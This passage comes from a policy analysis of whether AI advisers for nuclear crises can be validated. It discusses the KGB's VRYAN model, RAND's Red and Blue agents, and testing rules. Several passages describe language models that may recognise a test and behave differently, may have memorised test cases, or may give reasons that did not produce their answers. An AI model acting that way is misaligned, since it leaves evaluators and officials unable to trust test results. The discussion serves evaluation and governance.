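Some of the most important forecasts would never be scored, because they depend on a condition that is never met. In autumn 2022, according to the journalist Bob Woodward, American intelligence put the chance that President Putin would order the use of tactical nuclear weapons at 50 per cent if Ukrainian forces surrounded Russian troops in Kherson. The Russians withdrew that November before they were surrounded. If one adviser had sealed a forecast of 5 per cent and another had sealed one of 95 per cent, the outcome would not have shown which was better.

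For recommendations, each crisis provides only one case. At one nuclear crisis every four years, it would take 80 years to collect twenty.

The sealed files would still be worth keeping, because historians can score the advice if archives later reveal what the other side intended. By then, though, the adviser will probably have been out of use for decades.

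## Judging whether the missing record counts against all AI or mainly generative AI

Suppose a language model, a set of hand-written rules and an admiral all recommend the same naval blockade. Whoever gave the advice, evaluators cannot see what an air strike would have led to. Yet much of the current worry about AI advice in nuclear crises concerns chatbots, and a government might respond by banning generative systems from giving such advice while leaving other software alone. Here is an argument that the missing record does not support such a ban:

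1. To validate advice for nuclear crises, evaluators need to compare it with what happened in real ones.
2. There have been almost no real ones.
3. The shortage comes from the task, whatever technique the developers used.
4. So the shortage cannot by itself justify a rule that restricts only generative systems.

### Testing the four steps

The first step may require too much. Oreskes (1994), in *Verification Validation and Confirmation of Numerical Models in the Earth Sciences*, argues that nobody can demonstrate the truth of a model except in a closed system, where nothing outside the model affects the result. Her example is someone who honestly says they will stay home if it rains but is out in the rain the next day, presumably because something came up. By that standard, nobody could validate a weather forecaster either. But validation for a stated use requires only a good enough fit,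 and real outcomes can provide evidence of that fit without proving the model true.

Evaluators can also make some claims about a model without testing it on crises. For example, Bigelow and Davis would let analysts call a model "valid for exploratory analysis". That label is honest, but a leader cannot infer from it that the model's recommendation is good. The first step therefore holds for recommendations and for forecasts of nuclear use, but not for everything an adviser might do. The clearest exception is launch detection, where the right answer is a physical fact.

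The second step is the safest. Even Kroenig's generous list has only 20 crises.

Su, Wan and colleagues (2025) write in *Pragmatic Approaches to Governance at the Artificial Intelligence–Nuclear Nexus* that the lack of data on nuclear launches compels reliance on large language models. If so, the shortage affects techniques differently, because it rules out predictive systems that need many examples and pushes developers towards generative ones. But this difference concerns only the cases available to learn from, and all the techniques face the same shortage of cases to test on. "Compels" is also too strong, because developers can write rules instead, as they did in the 1970s and 1980s.

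A technique may need fewer test cases if it rests on a good theory, as a flight-path calculation does, but no technique has a comparable theory of what a frightened leader will do. *Not Oracles of the Battlefield* (Probasco, Burtell and colleagues, 2024) cites research showing that few tactical or operational models without a basis in physics have been adequately validated.

If the first three steps hold for recommendations, the fourth does too, because it is qualified by the words "by itself". Anyone who wants a rule for generative systems alone needs further premises.

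### The KGB's computer model

In the mid-1970s the KGB, the Soviet intelligence agency, developed a computer model to warn Soviet leaders when the United States might be tempted to launch a surprise nuclear attack. *The Soviet "War Scare"* (1990), a secret review by the US President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board, describes the model most fully. It went into service in 1979 as VRYAN, usually shortened to RYAN, the Russian acronym for "nuclear missile attack".

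VRYAN reportedly held 40,000 weighted pieces of data on military, economic and political strength. About 200 KGB employees entered new figures, and the state planning committee supplied secret data on the budget, the labour pool and currency reserves. The program fixed American strength at 100 and expressed Soviet strength as a share of it. Its experts thought the Soviet Union would be safe from an American first strike at 60, though they preferred 70, and dangerously inferior below 40. By 1984 the rating was 45, and the Politburo, the top Soviet leadership, received monthly reports from the model.

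A clerk could check the labour figures, and an engineer could verify that the program combined them correctly. But nobody could check the threshold of 40, because no state had ever launched a surprise nuclear attack when its rival became weak enough. KGB analysts assumed that the United States might do so if it gained a decisive lead. The closest thing to a test was the period before 1949, when the United States was the only state with nuclear weapons. It did not attack the Soviet Union, which is evidence against this assumption, though it had few bombs at the time.

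The weights were just as hard to check. According to the Board, the KGB reportedly chose its data from the factors it thought had decided the Second World War. An invented example shows how much the weights could matter. Suppose Soviet military strength was 60 per cent of American strength and Soviet economic strength was 35 per cent. If the military counts for 40 per cent of the total, the rating is

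0.4 × 60 + 0.6 × 35 = 45

If it counts for only 10 per cent, the rating is

0.1 × 60 + 0.9 × 35 = 37.5

The second figure is below the danger threshold, although nothing in the world has changed. If only the military counts, the rating is 60, and the Soviet Union is safe.

VRYAN may have measured relative strength roughly correctly and still been wrong about an attack, since none was coming. The Board believed that an accurate model would have shown the Soviet Union to be highly vulnerable. After a surprise attack, its surviving forces could have delivered only about a quarter of the 6,100 warheads it needed for its wartime objectives. But the question was whether the United States intended to attack, and VRYAN measured the balance of power instead, which was much easier to quantify.

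The Board could not tell how much the model influenced the Politburo's thinking. One partly censored passage mentions a pre-emptive Soviet attack within weeks of the rating falling below 40, but the Board found no evidence that the Politburo had made plans based on the ratings. It suspected that a single, scientific-looking number appealed to the Soviet leaders because almost all of them had trained as engineers.

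The KGB and its East German allies also had agents look for signs of war preparations, and this part of the programme left more records. *Forecasting Nuclear War*, by Schaefer, Jones and Fischer, describes a catalogue of 292 indicators, some of which concerned the White House car park. Oleg Gordievsky, a KGB officer who spied for Britain, said officers abroad had to report alarming information even when they doubted it. Moscow then became alarmed by the reports and asked for more. Having many indicators did not protect against error, because the people collecting them knew what Moscow was looking for.

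Benjamin Fischer, a former CIA officer, found no sign in the East German files that anyone had given these indicators numerical weights or set a tipping point. This seems to conflict with the Board's account of 40,000 weighted elements. Most likely, the weights belonged to the computer model of national strength, and the catalogue was a separate checklist for agents. But the files mention software and algorithm problems that apparently nobody solved, so the model may have worked less smoothly than the Board's sources suggested.

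### RAND's automated Red and Blue

RAND began work in 1980 on a system far more open than the KGB's. The Pentagon thought much American analysis of nuclear war was shallow. Wargames with human teams were richer, but they were slow, covered one scenario at a time, and could not be repeated exactly. *The Rand Strategy Assessment Center* (Davis and Winnefeld, 1983) describes the solution, which was to replace some or all of the human players with programs. The system became known as the RAND Strategy Assessment System.

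A program called Red Agent made decisions for the Soviet Union, and Blue Agent made them for the United States. Scenario Agent decided whether other countries would offer bases or join the war, and Force Agent tracked forces and calculated combat results. Before choosing a move, Red Agent could play a smaller game inside the main one to predict how the others would respond. The designers deliberately allowed its picture of Blue to be wrong, because they thought such mistakes were crucial to understanding escalation.

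The agents chose strategies from a range set by war plans rather than inventing their own, according to a RAND note. Experts in military operations wrote these plans, with branches for different circumstances. *Knowledge engineering for Rand Strategy Assessment Center military command level models* (Schwabe, 1985) describes rules that people could read and a computer could run. A simplified rule might be "If Blue has used a nuclear weapon and its allies are still united, offer a ceasefire."

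Davis and Winnefeld acknowledged fundamental uncertainty about how the Soviet Union, and even the United States, would behave. They therefore planned several versions of each side, called Ivan 1, Ivan 2, Sam 1, Sam 2 and so on. An analyst who disagreed with all of them could build another. This let analysts find out which assumptions changed the result, although just 20 yes-or-no assumptions can combine in about a million ways.

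Anyone with access could read a rule, trace a decision back to it, change the rule and rerun the simulated war. But no one could check whether Ivan 1 or Ivan 2 behaved more as the real Soviet leadership would in a nuclear war. Davis (1988) writes in *Applying Artificial Intelligence Techniques to Strategic-Level Gaming and Simulation* that the field has no body of acknowledged experts and no experimental data. Developers of medical software, by contrast, could learn from doctors who had seen their patients recover or die.

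Davis (1989), in *Some Lessons Learned from Building Red Agents*, reports that the rigour of writing a model could change fundamental perceptions about escalation. The system also let analysts vary the enemy's strategy, which most combat simulations left buried in their databases. These benefits improve how people think about a war, but they aren't evidence that an agent can predict one. A later RAND study of validating military models said that too little attention had been given to evaluating models of command decisions.

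RAND built its system for peacetime analysis, so it is a less direct precedent for a crisis adviser than the KGB's system. But together they support the third step of the argument. Almost no one outside the KGB could inspect its model, while RAND's rules were very easy to read for software, yet both systems' assumptions about the adversary went untested because there were no nuclear wars to test them against. Neither system was predictive. A predictive adviser would need real crises just as much for testing, and would also need them for training.

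### Substitutes for real cases differ

There are too few real crises to test an adviser on, so any confidence in it has to come from substitutes, such as reading its rules, replaying past cases and running simulations. Someone who wants a rule only for generative systems can accept all of this and still reasonably argue that these substitutes may work much better for some techniques than for others.

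Saltini (2025), in *Assessing the implications of integrating AI in nuclear decision-making systems*, comes closest to the view that the missing record counts mainly against generative AI. She firmly distinguishes between rule-based AI, basic machine learning and deep learning, which uses many layers of artificial neurons and includes large language models. She considers current deep-learning models unfit for high-stakes military uses such as nuclear ones, because they can be confidently wrong, are hard to understand, give hackers new ways in, and may not follow human values. But deep learning also includes systems that are not generative. Software that finds missile launchers in photographs usually relies on it, and only outputs labels.

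A calculation shows why the quality of a substitute matters. Suppose a buyer thinks there is a 50 per cent chance that an adviser has a serious fault, and that advisers without one always pass a certain test. If the test catches 80 per cent of faulty advisers, a pass lowers the chance of a fault to

(0.5 × 0.2) / (0.5 × 0.2 + 0.5) ≈ 17 per cent

Now suppose the adviser is a language model that may have memorised the test cases or may recognise that it is in a test. If the test then catches only 30 per cent of faulty advisers, a pass lowers the chance of a fault to

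(0.5 × 0.7) / (0.5 × 0.7 + 0.5) ≈ 41 per cent

The same pass is much weaker evidence. This table compares the three techniques, and its entries are judgements about typical systems:

| | Rule-based | Predictive | Generative |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inspectable reasoning | Good, though nobody can take in 40,000 weights at once | Good for a short formula, poor for a deep network | Poor; a model can write out reasons, but they may not be what produced the answer |
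| Contamination | The authors know how past crises ended | Developers can leave test cases out of training, but they know the history too | The model has probably read about the test cases and their outcomes |
| Range of outputs | Only what the authors provided for | A fixed set of labels or probabilities | Almost any text, including options nobody has tested |
| Stability between versions | Changes only when people edit it, and they can compare the edits | Retraining can change many outputs at once | Retraining can change many outputs at once, and a vendor may replace a hosted model |
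| Behaviour under test | Normally the same as in use | Normally the same as in use, if the inputs are similar | May change if the model recognises a test |

Overall, the missing record counts more against generative systems than against other AI, but some of the differences are easier to remove than others. A government can run its own copy of a model and refuse updates. It can also restrict the model to a fixed menu of answers, although this makes the model much less useful. Contamination and behaviour under test are harder to deal with, because the evaluator may not know how much they affected a score.

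Rule-based software can also behave differently in tests if someone writes it that way. Volkswagen's engine software detected emissions tests and reduced pollution only during them. An inspector with the full code could have found those instructions, but nobody can yet search a language model for such behaviour with similar confidence.

Readable rules are useful mainly for finding bad advice. A Soviet official who asked where the threshold of 40 came from might have learned that it had little basis. But a rule can look sensible to everyone who reads it and still be wrong about the adversary. Saltini says that making the reasoning of current deep-learning models more transparent reduces their performance somewhat, so a government may have to choose between software it can read and software that does better on the available tests.

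### Advantages of generative systems

Users can ask a language model new questions much more easily than they could the older systems, as the thousands of prompts in the CSIS and Scale AI benchmark show. The KGB's model accepted only the data its designers had allowed for. If the American President had just offered talks, its users could not have asked whether this changed the danger unless one of the model's 40,000 elements covered it. RAND's agents could run many variants of a war, but only with rules that someone had already written.

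Evaluators can also test a language model on many related tasks with known answers, such as forecasting border clashes and summarising ordinary intelligence reports. An old rule-based model of nuclear war could do nothing else, so it had no record at all. In the calculation above, five independent tests that each catch 30 per cent of faulty advisers would together catch 83 per cent, slightly more than the single good test. But the tests might not be independent, because a model that can detect one may be able to detect all five.

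Hand-written rules also contain the theories of the experts who write them. An expert who believes that nuclear threats make adversaries back down will write different rules from one who believes that threats provoke attacks. Language models contain theories too, but these come from training on a mixture of texts that nobody chose for the purpose, and they are harder to find than the theories in hand-written rules. A model can at least set out several of them when asked.

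This could be valuable, because the President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board mainly complained that American intelligence in 1984 had settled on one firm conclusion. The Board wanted analysts to set out several explanations, each with a probability and an estimate of the harm from wrongly rejecting it. Suppose there was a 20 per cent chance that Soviet leaders truly feared an attack and an 80 per cent chance that their warnings were propaganda. If ignoring a real fear would do 100 units of harm and taking precautions against a bluff would do 5, the expected harm is 0.2 × 100 = 20 from ignoring the warnings and 0.8 × 5 = 4 from taking precautions. Precautions are therefore better, even though propaganda is four times as likely.

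A language model could draft such an assessment in seconds, including the alternative explanations that a rating of 45 leaves out. But the probabilities and estimates of harm would still need some basis, and the model has no more examples of nuclear war to learn from than the analysts had.

### Whether AI can adapt to novelty

Scharre said in the January 2025 debate that "humans can flexibly respond to novel conditions, and AI can't," Breaking Defense reported. He said AI would be "effectively blind" in a situation outside its training data, so he expected it to fail catastrophically in a nuclear crisis. If this were true of all AI, it would be a strong reason not to use AI as an adviser in nuclear crises, with or without a test record.

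Some of the best evidence for his worry comes from predictive systems. Probasco and colleagues point out that software for predicting shopping, traffic and supply chains began to fail in 2020, when the pandemic changed people's habits. They also warn that a model trained to find flooded buildings in Houston would not necessarily work in Germany or Russia. Saltini describes rule-based systems as also unreliable in situations outside their predefined rules. Trouble with new situations is therefore a poor reason to single out generative systems.

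The claim has also become less plausible as a statement about AI in general. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of unfamiliar, game-like environments in which a system has to work out the goal and the rules without instructions. Humans can solve all of them. When the ARC Prize Foundation released the test in March 2026, the best of the leading models scored about 0.5 per cent. The foundation reported 30.2 per cent for Claude Opus 5 on 24 July and 62.7 per cent for GPT-6 Astra on 3 September.

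Astra also scored 99.9 per cent that day using OpenAI's own features for managing what the model keeps in its working memory. The foundation treats 62.7 per cent as the like-for-like figure, and the gap shows how much the software around a model can change its results. Either score is hard to reconcile with the claim that AI cannot adapt to novelty at all. Scharre could still make the more modest claim that AI adapts less reliably than people, which is harder to test.

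Even a perfect score on these puzzles would not validate an AI's advice in a nuclear crisis. Each puzzle has a known solution, so the evaluator can tell whether the system found it. The system can also try an action and learn from the result, but a leader cannot launch a missile to find out how the adversary reacts. The puzzles also do not include a rival government that studies the adviser and tries to deceive it. The scores remove one reason to expect AI to fail, but they do not measure how often it would fail in a crisis.

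Scharre's confidence in humans deserves the same scrutiny, because people can also fail to adapt to an unusual situation. Petrov's case supports his view, since Petrov correctly doubted a warning of a kind he had not met before. But in May and August 1984, American intelligence estimates stated firmly that Soviet leaders saw no genuine danger of imminent conflict. The Board later concluded that the evidence had not justified such certainty and that the analysts had explained away facts that did not fit.

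Sometimes both people and software fail to adapt because they lack a necessary fact. Lin (2025), in *Nuclear Weapons in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, illustrates this with the story of a test tape being mistaken for an attack. Knowing that the missiles were simulated required information from outside the command system. Better reasoning might have prompted someone to ask for that information, but could not have supplied it.

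### Rules by task, by technique, or both

Lin, a Stanford researcher, wants governments to assess the risk of AI in nuclear forces function by function. He suggests six questions, including whether people have time to review the output and whether anyone can judge it against ground truth. His rough answers on ground truth are "usually" for situation monitoring, "sometimes" for planning and "no" for decision-making. Decision-making also fails on the stakes, the time for review and the means of limiting the damage if something goes wrong. He presents this as the start of a discussion, but it implies that AI crisis advice would have the same problem if developers replaced a chatbot with hand-written rules.

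The human-control pledges are also defined by task, since they cover the decision to use nuclear weapons whatever software is involved. Su and colleagues note that states have not yet defined which actions must stay under human oversight. A task rule for advisers would have to be more precise. For example, it might bar any software from recommending a nuclear response unless its developers have met a stated standard of evidence.

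Saltini's firm line could support a rule based on technique, although she also says the risk depends on where the AI sits in the system and on the human control and backups around it. Mineiro, who defended AI in the CSIS debate, also preferred software that finds patterns to software that generates content. Neither proposes restricting only generative systems on the grounds that crisis data are missing.

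Probasco and colleagues combine the two approaches. They do not consider language models inherently inappropriate for decision support, but they want developers to limit each system to a defined set of tested tasks. They are particularly wary of an all-purpose "battle buddy" that identifies enemy units, analyses intelligence and suggests courses of action through one chat window, because users would probably push it into untested tasks. This concern is greater for generative systems because they will answer almost any question.

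A rule restricting only generative systems would need at least four further premises:

- Generative systems have weaker evidence behind them than the software that would replace them on the same task.
- Developers cannot make up the difference by freezing the version, limiting the answers or testing on unpublished cases.
- Officials who could not use a generative adviser would turn to something safer.
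- Regulators can tell which systems are generative.

The first is plausible for replays of famous crises, where contamination is worst. It is less plausible for tests on new scenarios, where a language model can answer far more questions than the alternatives. The second is partly an open research question. The third is easy to overlook. An official who loses access to a chatbot might consult an experienced colleague or rely on a rating like the KGB's that looks more objective than it is. Nobody seems to have studied which is more likely.

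The fourth would cause problems in practice. A developer could restrict a language model to two answers, "attack" and "no attack", and call it a predictive system. A developer could also have a predictive system estimate the probability of an attack and a language model write the briefing around it. Lin also points out that Russian and Western views of what counts as AI differ greatly, which would make it hard to agree on an international rule based on technique. Su and colleagues suggest that nuclear-armed states identify the specific attributes of AI systems that they find destabilising. This might work better than naming techniques. For instance, a rule against replacing the model during a crisis would apply to all three.

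The most defensible approach is to require the same evidence from any adviser that recommends a nuclear response, whatever technique it uses, and to add extra tests for generative systems. A ban on generative advisers alone would not have stopped the KGB from sending its monthly rating to the Politburo. Under the extra tests, developers of generative advisers would also have to address contamination, evaluation awareness and inconsistent answers. Generative systems would be treated differently because of known weaknesses in the tests, not because the crisis record is missing.

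## Deciding what an unvalidated adviser may be used for

A government may still be able to use an AI adviser whose recommendations nobody can validate. Hodges examined this problem for military combat models. He called a model "bad" if data contradicted it, if it was grossly implausible in some respect, or if nobody had the data to check it. An adviser that recommends nuclear responses is bad in the third sense, even if its advice is excellent.

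Hodges found six legitimate uses for bad models, and each needs its own kind of check. The nuclear examples here are illustrations:

| Use | Nuclear example | How to check it |
|---|---|---|
| Organising data | Displaying sensor logs on one screen | Compare the display with the logs |
| Running a routine system with measurable results | Scheduling repairs at missile sites | Measure whether more equipment works |
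| Arguing from an easy case to a harder one | Rejecting an adviser that fails even with perfect data | Show that the real case is harder |
| Prompting ideas | Listing objections to a war plan | Judge each objection by other means |
| Illustrating an idea in order to sell it | A mock-up of a new briefing screen | Make sure the benefits are real |
| Training people to behave in a certain way | Playing the adversary in a staff exercise | Test whether staff behave that way afterwards |

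One of his examples is DRIVE, a RAND program that scheduled repairs for the US Air Force. It treated part failures as more predictable than decades of data showed them to be, yet early results suggested that it worked as claimed. The false assumption did not matter because the Air Force could measure the repairs. The same defence could justify using an unvalidated program to schedule missile maintenance, but not to advise on whether to fire the missiles.

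Arguing from an easy case is more useful for nuclear advice. A colleague of Hodges did this with exotic new weapons, using a combat simulation called JANUS that assumed they always worked as advertised. He could reject the weapons that did badly even under that assumption, but the simulation could not show that the others were worth buying. Evaluators could similarly give an adviser complete, accurate data with no jamming or deception. If it still recommends a launch during a false alarm, it is unlikely to do better in a real crisis. But the test has to be easier than reality in every way that matters. A language model that treats a launch as a harmless game move might fail the test for a reason that would not apply in a real crisis.

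Hodges thought that a bad model used to prompt ideas "can suggest, but it cannot reveal truth". He half-jokingly proposed hiring his 15-year-old nephew to fill in the blanks in briefing charts with numbers. Analysts would throw away any chart they could not explain and look for real evidence to support the rest. He argued that they would be in the same logical position as if a combat model had produced the numbers. A language model should have better ideas than the nephew, but it can also write a plausible explanation for almost any of them, so analysts who keep every idea that has one would throw very little away.

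### Exploring assumptions instead of predicting

Steven Bankes, also at RAND, turned the idea of a model as a source of suggestions into a method. His *Exploratory Modeling and the Use of Simulation for Policy Analysis* (1992) distinguishes models that people can test by experiment from those they can't. Bankes notes that nobody can stage World War III several times. His journal article *Exploratory Modeling for Policy Analysis* (1993) describes using computational experiments to help people reason under significant uncertainty. When no single correct model is available, analysts should try many plausible ones and look for conclusions that hold in all of them.

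Take the limited nuclear strike from the earlier wargame example, which scored +10 if the adversary backed down and −100 if it retaliated, against 0 for doing nothing. Instead of guessing p, the chance that the adversary backs down, an analyst can work out how high it would have to be for the strike to beat doing nothing:

10p − 100(1 − p) > 0, so p > 100/110 ≈ 91 per cent

The analyst still doesn't know p, but anyone who recommends the strike now has to explain why they are at least 91 per cent sure that the adversary would back down. Anyone who thinks retaliation would be worse than −100 has to be surer still. If retaliation scores −1,000, the threshold rises to 99 per cent.

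Bankes compares the computer to a blackboard. People use a blackboard to work through the details of an argument, but nobody finds the argument convincing because it came from a blackboard. An officer can check the 91 per cent by hand, and the argument would be just as good without the software. A briefing slide that reads "the model recommends a limited strike" gives the officer no reason to accept the recommendation except that it came from the model.

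### Sorting nuclear uses by how much depends on the output

Austin Long's paper for the Federation of American Scientists roundtable ranks nuclear uses of AI by risk and benefit compared with current practice. He puts logistics, predictive maintenance and routine updates of cryptographic keys at the low-risk end. He places software that redesigns an attack in real time near the high-risk end, even if it needs authorisation first.

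For an unvalidated adviser, it also matters whether someone can catch a wrong output before it does harm. The following order is a judgement:

| Use | What happens if the output is wrong | What users need first |
|---|---|---|
| Playing an adversary in training | Staff may learn the software's habits instead of the enemy's | Instructors who point out what is unrealistic |
| Criticising a war plan in peacetime | Planners waste time on a poor objection | Planners who can judge objections themselves |
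| Summarising reports | Readers can find the error if they open the originals | Tests of faithfulness, and time to read |
| Adding options during a crisis | Staff can reject an unworkable option, but may overlook a missing one | A separate feasibility check and a list that staff wrote first |
| Estimating whether an attack is real | Leaders may have only minutes to notice | Measured error rates and independent sensors |
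| Recommending a nuclear response | Nobody can reliably tell, even afterwards | Evidence that does not exist |

A use can move down this table when time runs short. Hodges accepted that a bad model could help military staff during operations, because its output might give them ideas they would never have had, and they have information the model cannot have. That works in a two-week standoff, but with ten minutes left, staff may have no time to use that information, so a suggestion becomes a recommendation in practice.

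Saving time can also be harmful. One roundtable panellist argued that slowness can help calm a crisis because it leaves room for diplomatic contacts. A summary that saves an hour is valuable if staff use the hour to check it or talk to the other side, but less so if the leader decides an hour earlier.

### The case for precaution

In his article for the Arms Control Association, Shanahan argues that no current simulation can capture all of nuclear command and control during a real crisis, so exercises, wargames and tabletop simulations are "crucial, yet insufficient". He suggests there may be no better case for applying the precautionary principle, whose strong form requires anyone who wants to introduce something potentially catastrophic to show that it is safe.

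He worries particularly about errors spreading through connected systems. Suppose five programs work in sequence. The first reads satellite images, the second tracks military units, the third estimates their readiness, the fourth estimates the adversary's intentions, and the last drafts a briefing. If each is right 95 per cent of the time and their errors are independent, all five are right only about 77 per cent of the time (0.95⁵). A government that tested each program separately would see only the 95 per cent scores, not the lower figure for the whole sequence.

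Shanahan would allow some uses of AI in the nuclear enterprise. He expects it to be highly valuable in warhead design and in weapon safety and security. He wants leaders to require explicit disclosure of any use of generative AI in assessments that help staff develop nuclear options. Disclosure would take little effort, and it makes sense even for someone who rejects the rest of his argument.

The precautionary principle, if applied strictly, would rule out AI recommendations on nuclear use indefinitely, because nobody can collect the evidence it requires. It would also rule out many existing procedures if someone proposed them today. The principle is more workable as a rule about new risks. A government would then keep its current arrangements until the evidence for a change is good enough for the particular use.

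### The case for use

Leo Keay argues in *AI Will Not Start Nuclear War*, an article for a network of young specialists at the British defence think tank RUSI, that refusing to use AI for analysis is itself a risk. Nuclear theory rests on a few crises, theoretical models and limited wargames. Keay thinks AI simulations can stress-test that theory across many more scenarios than people could play.

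He gave a language model military doctrine, historical cases and insights from wargames, and made it weigh escalation against restraint at each decision. He then ran it hundreds of times on imagined wars, including one between the United States and China over Taiwan in 2030. A side tended to use nuclear weapons first when it was about to lose the conventional war in the region, not when its survival was at stake. The strikes were usually limited, and decisive victories were rare.

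Keay says his goal is exploration, not prediction, but some of these findings are about how often something happens, and a model's games are weak evidence of how often it would happen in a war. He reports that tabletop exercises and political-military analysis led him to similar conclusions about when nuclear use is most plausible. This is somewhat reassuring, but the model had already received insights from wargames, so some of the agreement may come from those insights.

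His case is stronger if analysts use the model to find possibilities instead of estimating frequencies. Suppose a war plan assumes that the adversary will treat a strike on an air defence radar as purely conventional. If in one run out of 500 the adversary reads it as the start of an attack on its nuclear forces, planners can ask whether that reading makes sense, given where the radar is and what it protects. If it does, they have found a gap in the plan without needing a probability from the model.

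Shanahan is mostly concerned with software that feeds into live decisions, and Keay with analysis before a war, so a government could accept much of both arguments. But analysis done before a war can still affect decisions in a crisis through doctrine and war plans, just as Proud Prophet contributed to a change in American policy. Planners should therefore put a simulation's finding into a plan only if they can defend it without citing the simulation.

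### Human advisers are unvalidated too

Even Shanahan calls humans "highly fallible", though he does not think this makes AI always the answer. No general has a record in nuclear war either, so excluding software for lacking one looks like a double standard.

One reply is that people make different mistakes, while a widely used system can repeat the same mistake everywhere. Suppose a leader follows the majority of five human advisers, each of whom is wrong 20 per cent of the time. If their errors are independent, the majority is wrong about 6 per cent of the time. If all five instead rely on the same AI adviser, which is wrong 10 per cent of the time, they will all be wrong together 10 per cent of the time. The group's advice is then worse, even though the AI is wrong half as often as each human adviser was alone.

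The result depends on how independent the human advisers are. If they all trained at the same institutions and read the same intelligence, they might always be wrong together. The group would then be wrong 20 per cent of the time, and the software would be an improvement. Developers can also correct a known fault in every copy of a program at once, which is harder to do with a belief shared by a generation of officers.

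Shared software can also create false confirmation. A president might hear the same assessment from an intelligence agency, a military staff and an allied government and count three sources, when there may be only one if all three used the same model. Shanahan's disclosure rule would help if it included the model's name and version. A government could also have one team prepare its advice without AI, though this would take staff time and would work only if the team did not see the AI's answer first.

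### A testing regime and barriers against drift

The Federation of American Scientists offered several policy options for discussion in March 2026, which the roundtable's participants did not necessarily endorse. One is a testing regime specifically for nuclear uses of AI. Participants had described AI models as "spiky", meaning very good at some tasks and unexpectedly poor at others, which makes general certification difficult. Under the proposal, evaluators would test each use separately for reliability, false alarms, manipulation by an adversary, cybersecurity, and changes in performance over time.

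They would also test the people and the software together under realistic conditions. Suppose an adviser classifies 90 per cent of test cases correctly. If officers always agree with it, the team also scores 90 per cent and the human check adds nothing. If they overrule it mainly when it is right, the team does worse than the software would alone. Testing the software alone would give 90 per cent in both cases.

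Another option is to create "firebreaks", barriers that stop support tools from gradually taking on more dangerous functions. Using a tool for such a function would require a new review, new tests and new authorisation. This would address the drift in Long's imagined upgrades to the President's Black Book, but officials would have to notice when a tool crosses a barrier. Suppose a program that summarises reports starts listing the most urgent ones first. It still produces summaries, but its output now includes a judgement about what a leader should worry about. A workable rule would name changes that anyone can see, such as ranking items, adding a probability, using a new source of data, or sending the output to a more senior person.

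The proposal does not specify how well a system must perform to pass. For recommendations, a testing regime could easily end up certifying systems based on whatever evaluators can measure. A government could avoid this by deciding in advance which uses it will not certify until better evidence exists.

### What American rules already require

The US Department of Defense's *DoD Instruction 5000.61* (2024) covers models and simulations that support the department's decisions. Officials must verify and validate them throughout their life cycles and accredit them "for a specific intended use", which means officially certifying that they are acceptable for that use. The amount of work should reflect the importance and risk of the use.

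The records must identify the version, the intended use, the acceptance criteria, the sources and dates of the data, the results, the limitations, and the person or body that accepted the model. The instruction would clearly cover a crisis simulator, but it does not mention AI advisers, so it is less clear whether it would cover a language model that writes recommendations. It also makes the Defense Intelligence Agency the final authority on how models represent foreign forces and capabilities, though that does not obviously include a foreign leader's willingness to use nuclear weapons.

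The Department of Defense's *DoD Manual 5000.101* (2024) governs operational testing of AI systems, which shows how a system performs in conditions similar to its real use. Testers need a set of data that shares no examples with the training data and that the developers never see. The set should include unfamiliar conditions. Testers must also evaluate the human and the machine as a team, consider the consequences of errors, and continue testing after the system enters service.

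These are good requirements, but as issued in December 2024, the manual did not apply to generative AI or reinforcement learning (training by trial and error). The department intended to add them once test procedures had matured. The manual therefore left out large language models, for which its ban on sharing test data with developers would matter most.

A predictive adviser could also comply without being tested on data from a real crisis. The independent data may be synthetic and may come from existing planning scenarios. This is reasonable, since there are no real data from a nuclear attack, but a buyer should not take "passed operational testing" to mean "works in a nuclear crisis". The Department of Defense's separate *DoD Manual 5000.102* (2024) covers the validation of simulations used in operational tests. The department's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled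 Systems Guidebook* (2025) gives non-binding guidance on testing during development.

### A sample validation statement

The statement below is for a fictional adviser called Plover. Most of its entries follow the minimum records in DoD Instruction 5000.61. The last entry, an expiry date, is an addition because the instruction doesn't set one.

| Item | Statement |
|---|---|
| System | Plover 3.1, a language model with fixed instructions and no internet access |
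| Task | Summarising up to 50 intelligence reports on foreign missile forces, with a link from each sentence to its source |
| Evidence | An independent team tested it on 1,200 sets of unpublished reports. Nine summaries (0.75%) contained a claim that the reports did not support; the 95% upper limit on this rate is 1.3%. Thirty (2.5%) left out a report that reviewers had marked as essential. |
| Human check | Officers with 30 minutes and the original reports caught 31 of 40 planted errors. Officers with 5 minutes caught 14 of 40. |
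| Conditions covered | Peacetime reports in English from 2024 to 2026, read by trained officers with at least 30 minutes |
| Not tested | Whether the reports were true, deliberate deception, reports from a nuclear crisis, forecasts, and recommendations |
| Accepted by | The head of the intelligence centre, for this task only, on 1 September 2026 |
| Lapses | On 1 September 2027, or earlier if anyone changes the model, its instructions or its sources, or if a state covered by the reports puts its nuclear forces on higher alert |

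Under the last condition, the statement would lapse during an alert, when the summaries matter most, because every test used peacetime reports. Staff could keep using Plover after an alert began, as long as they treated its summaries as unvalidated and read the important reports themselves. If the government wants a statement that remains valid during an alert, it has to pay for tests on crisis reports, such as unreleased ones from past standoffs.

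Plover's vendor might prefer to advertise it as "validated on historical crises". Suppose the vendor gave Plover published histories of twenty crises, asked for summaries, and had historians approve all twenty. The claim would have some basis, but a buyer would probably take it to mean that Plover gives good advice in a crisis. Even the one-line program that always reports "no attack" could carry the same label, because the label leaves out the task, the number of crises, who chose them, whether the model had already read about them, what counted as a correct answer, and which version took the test.
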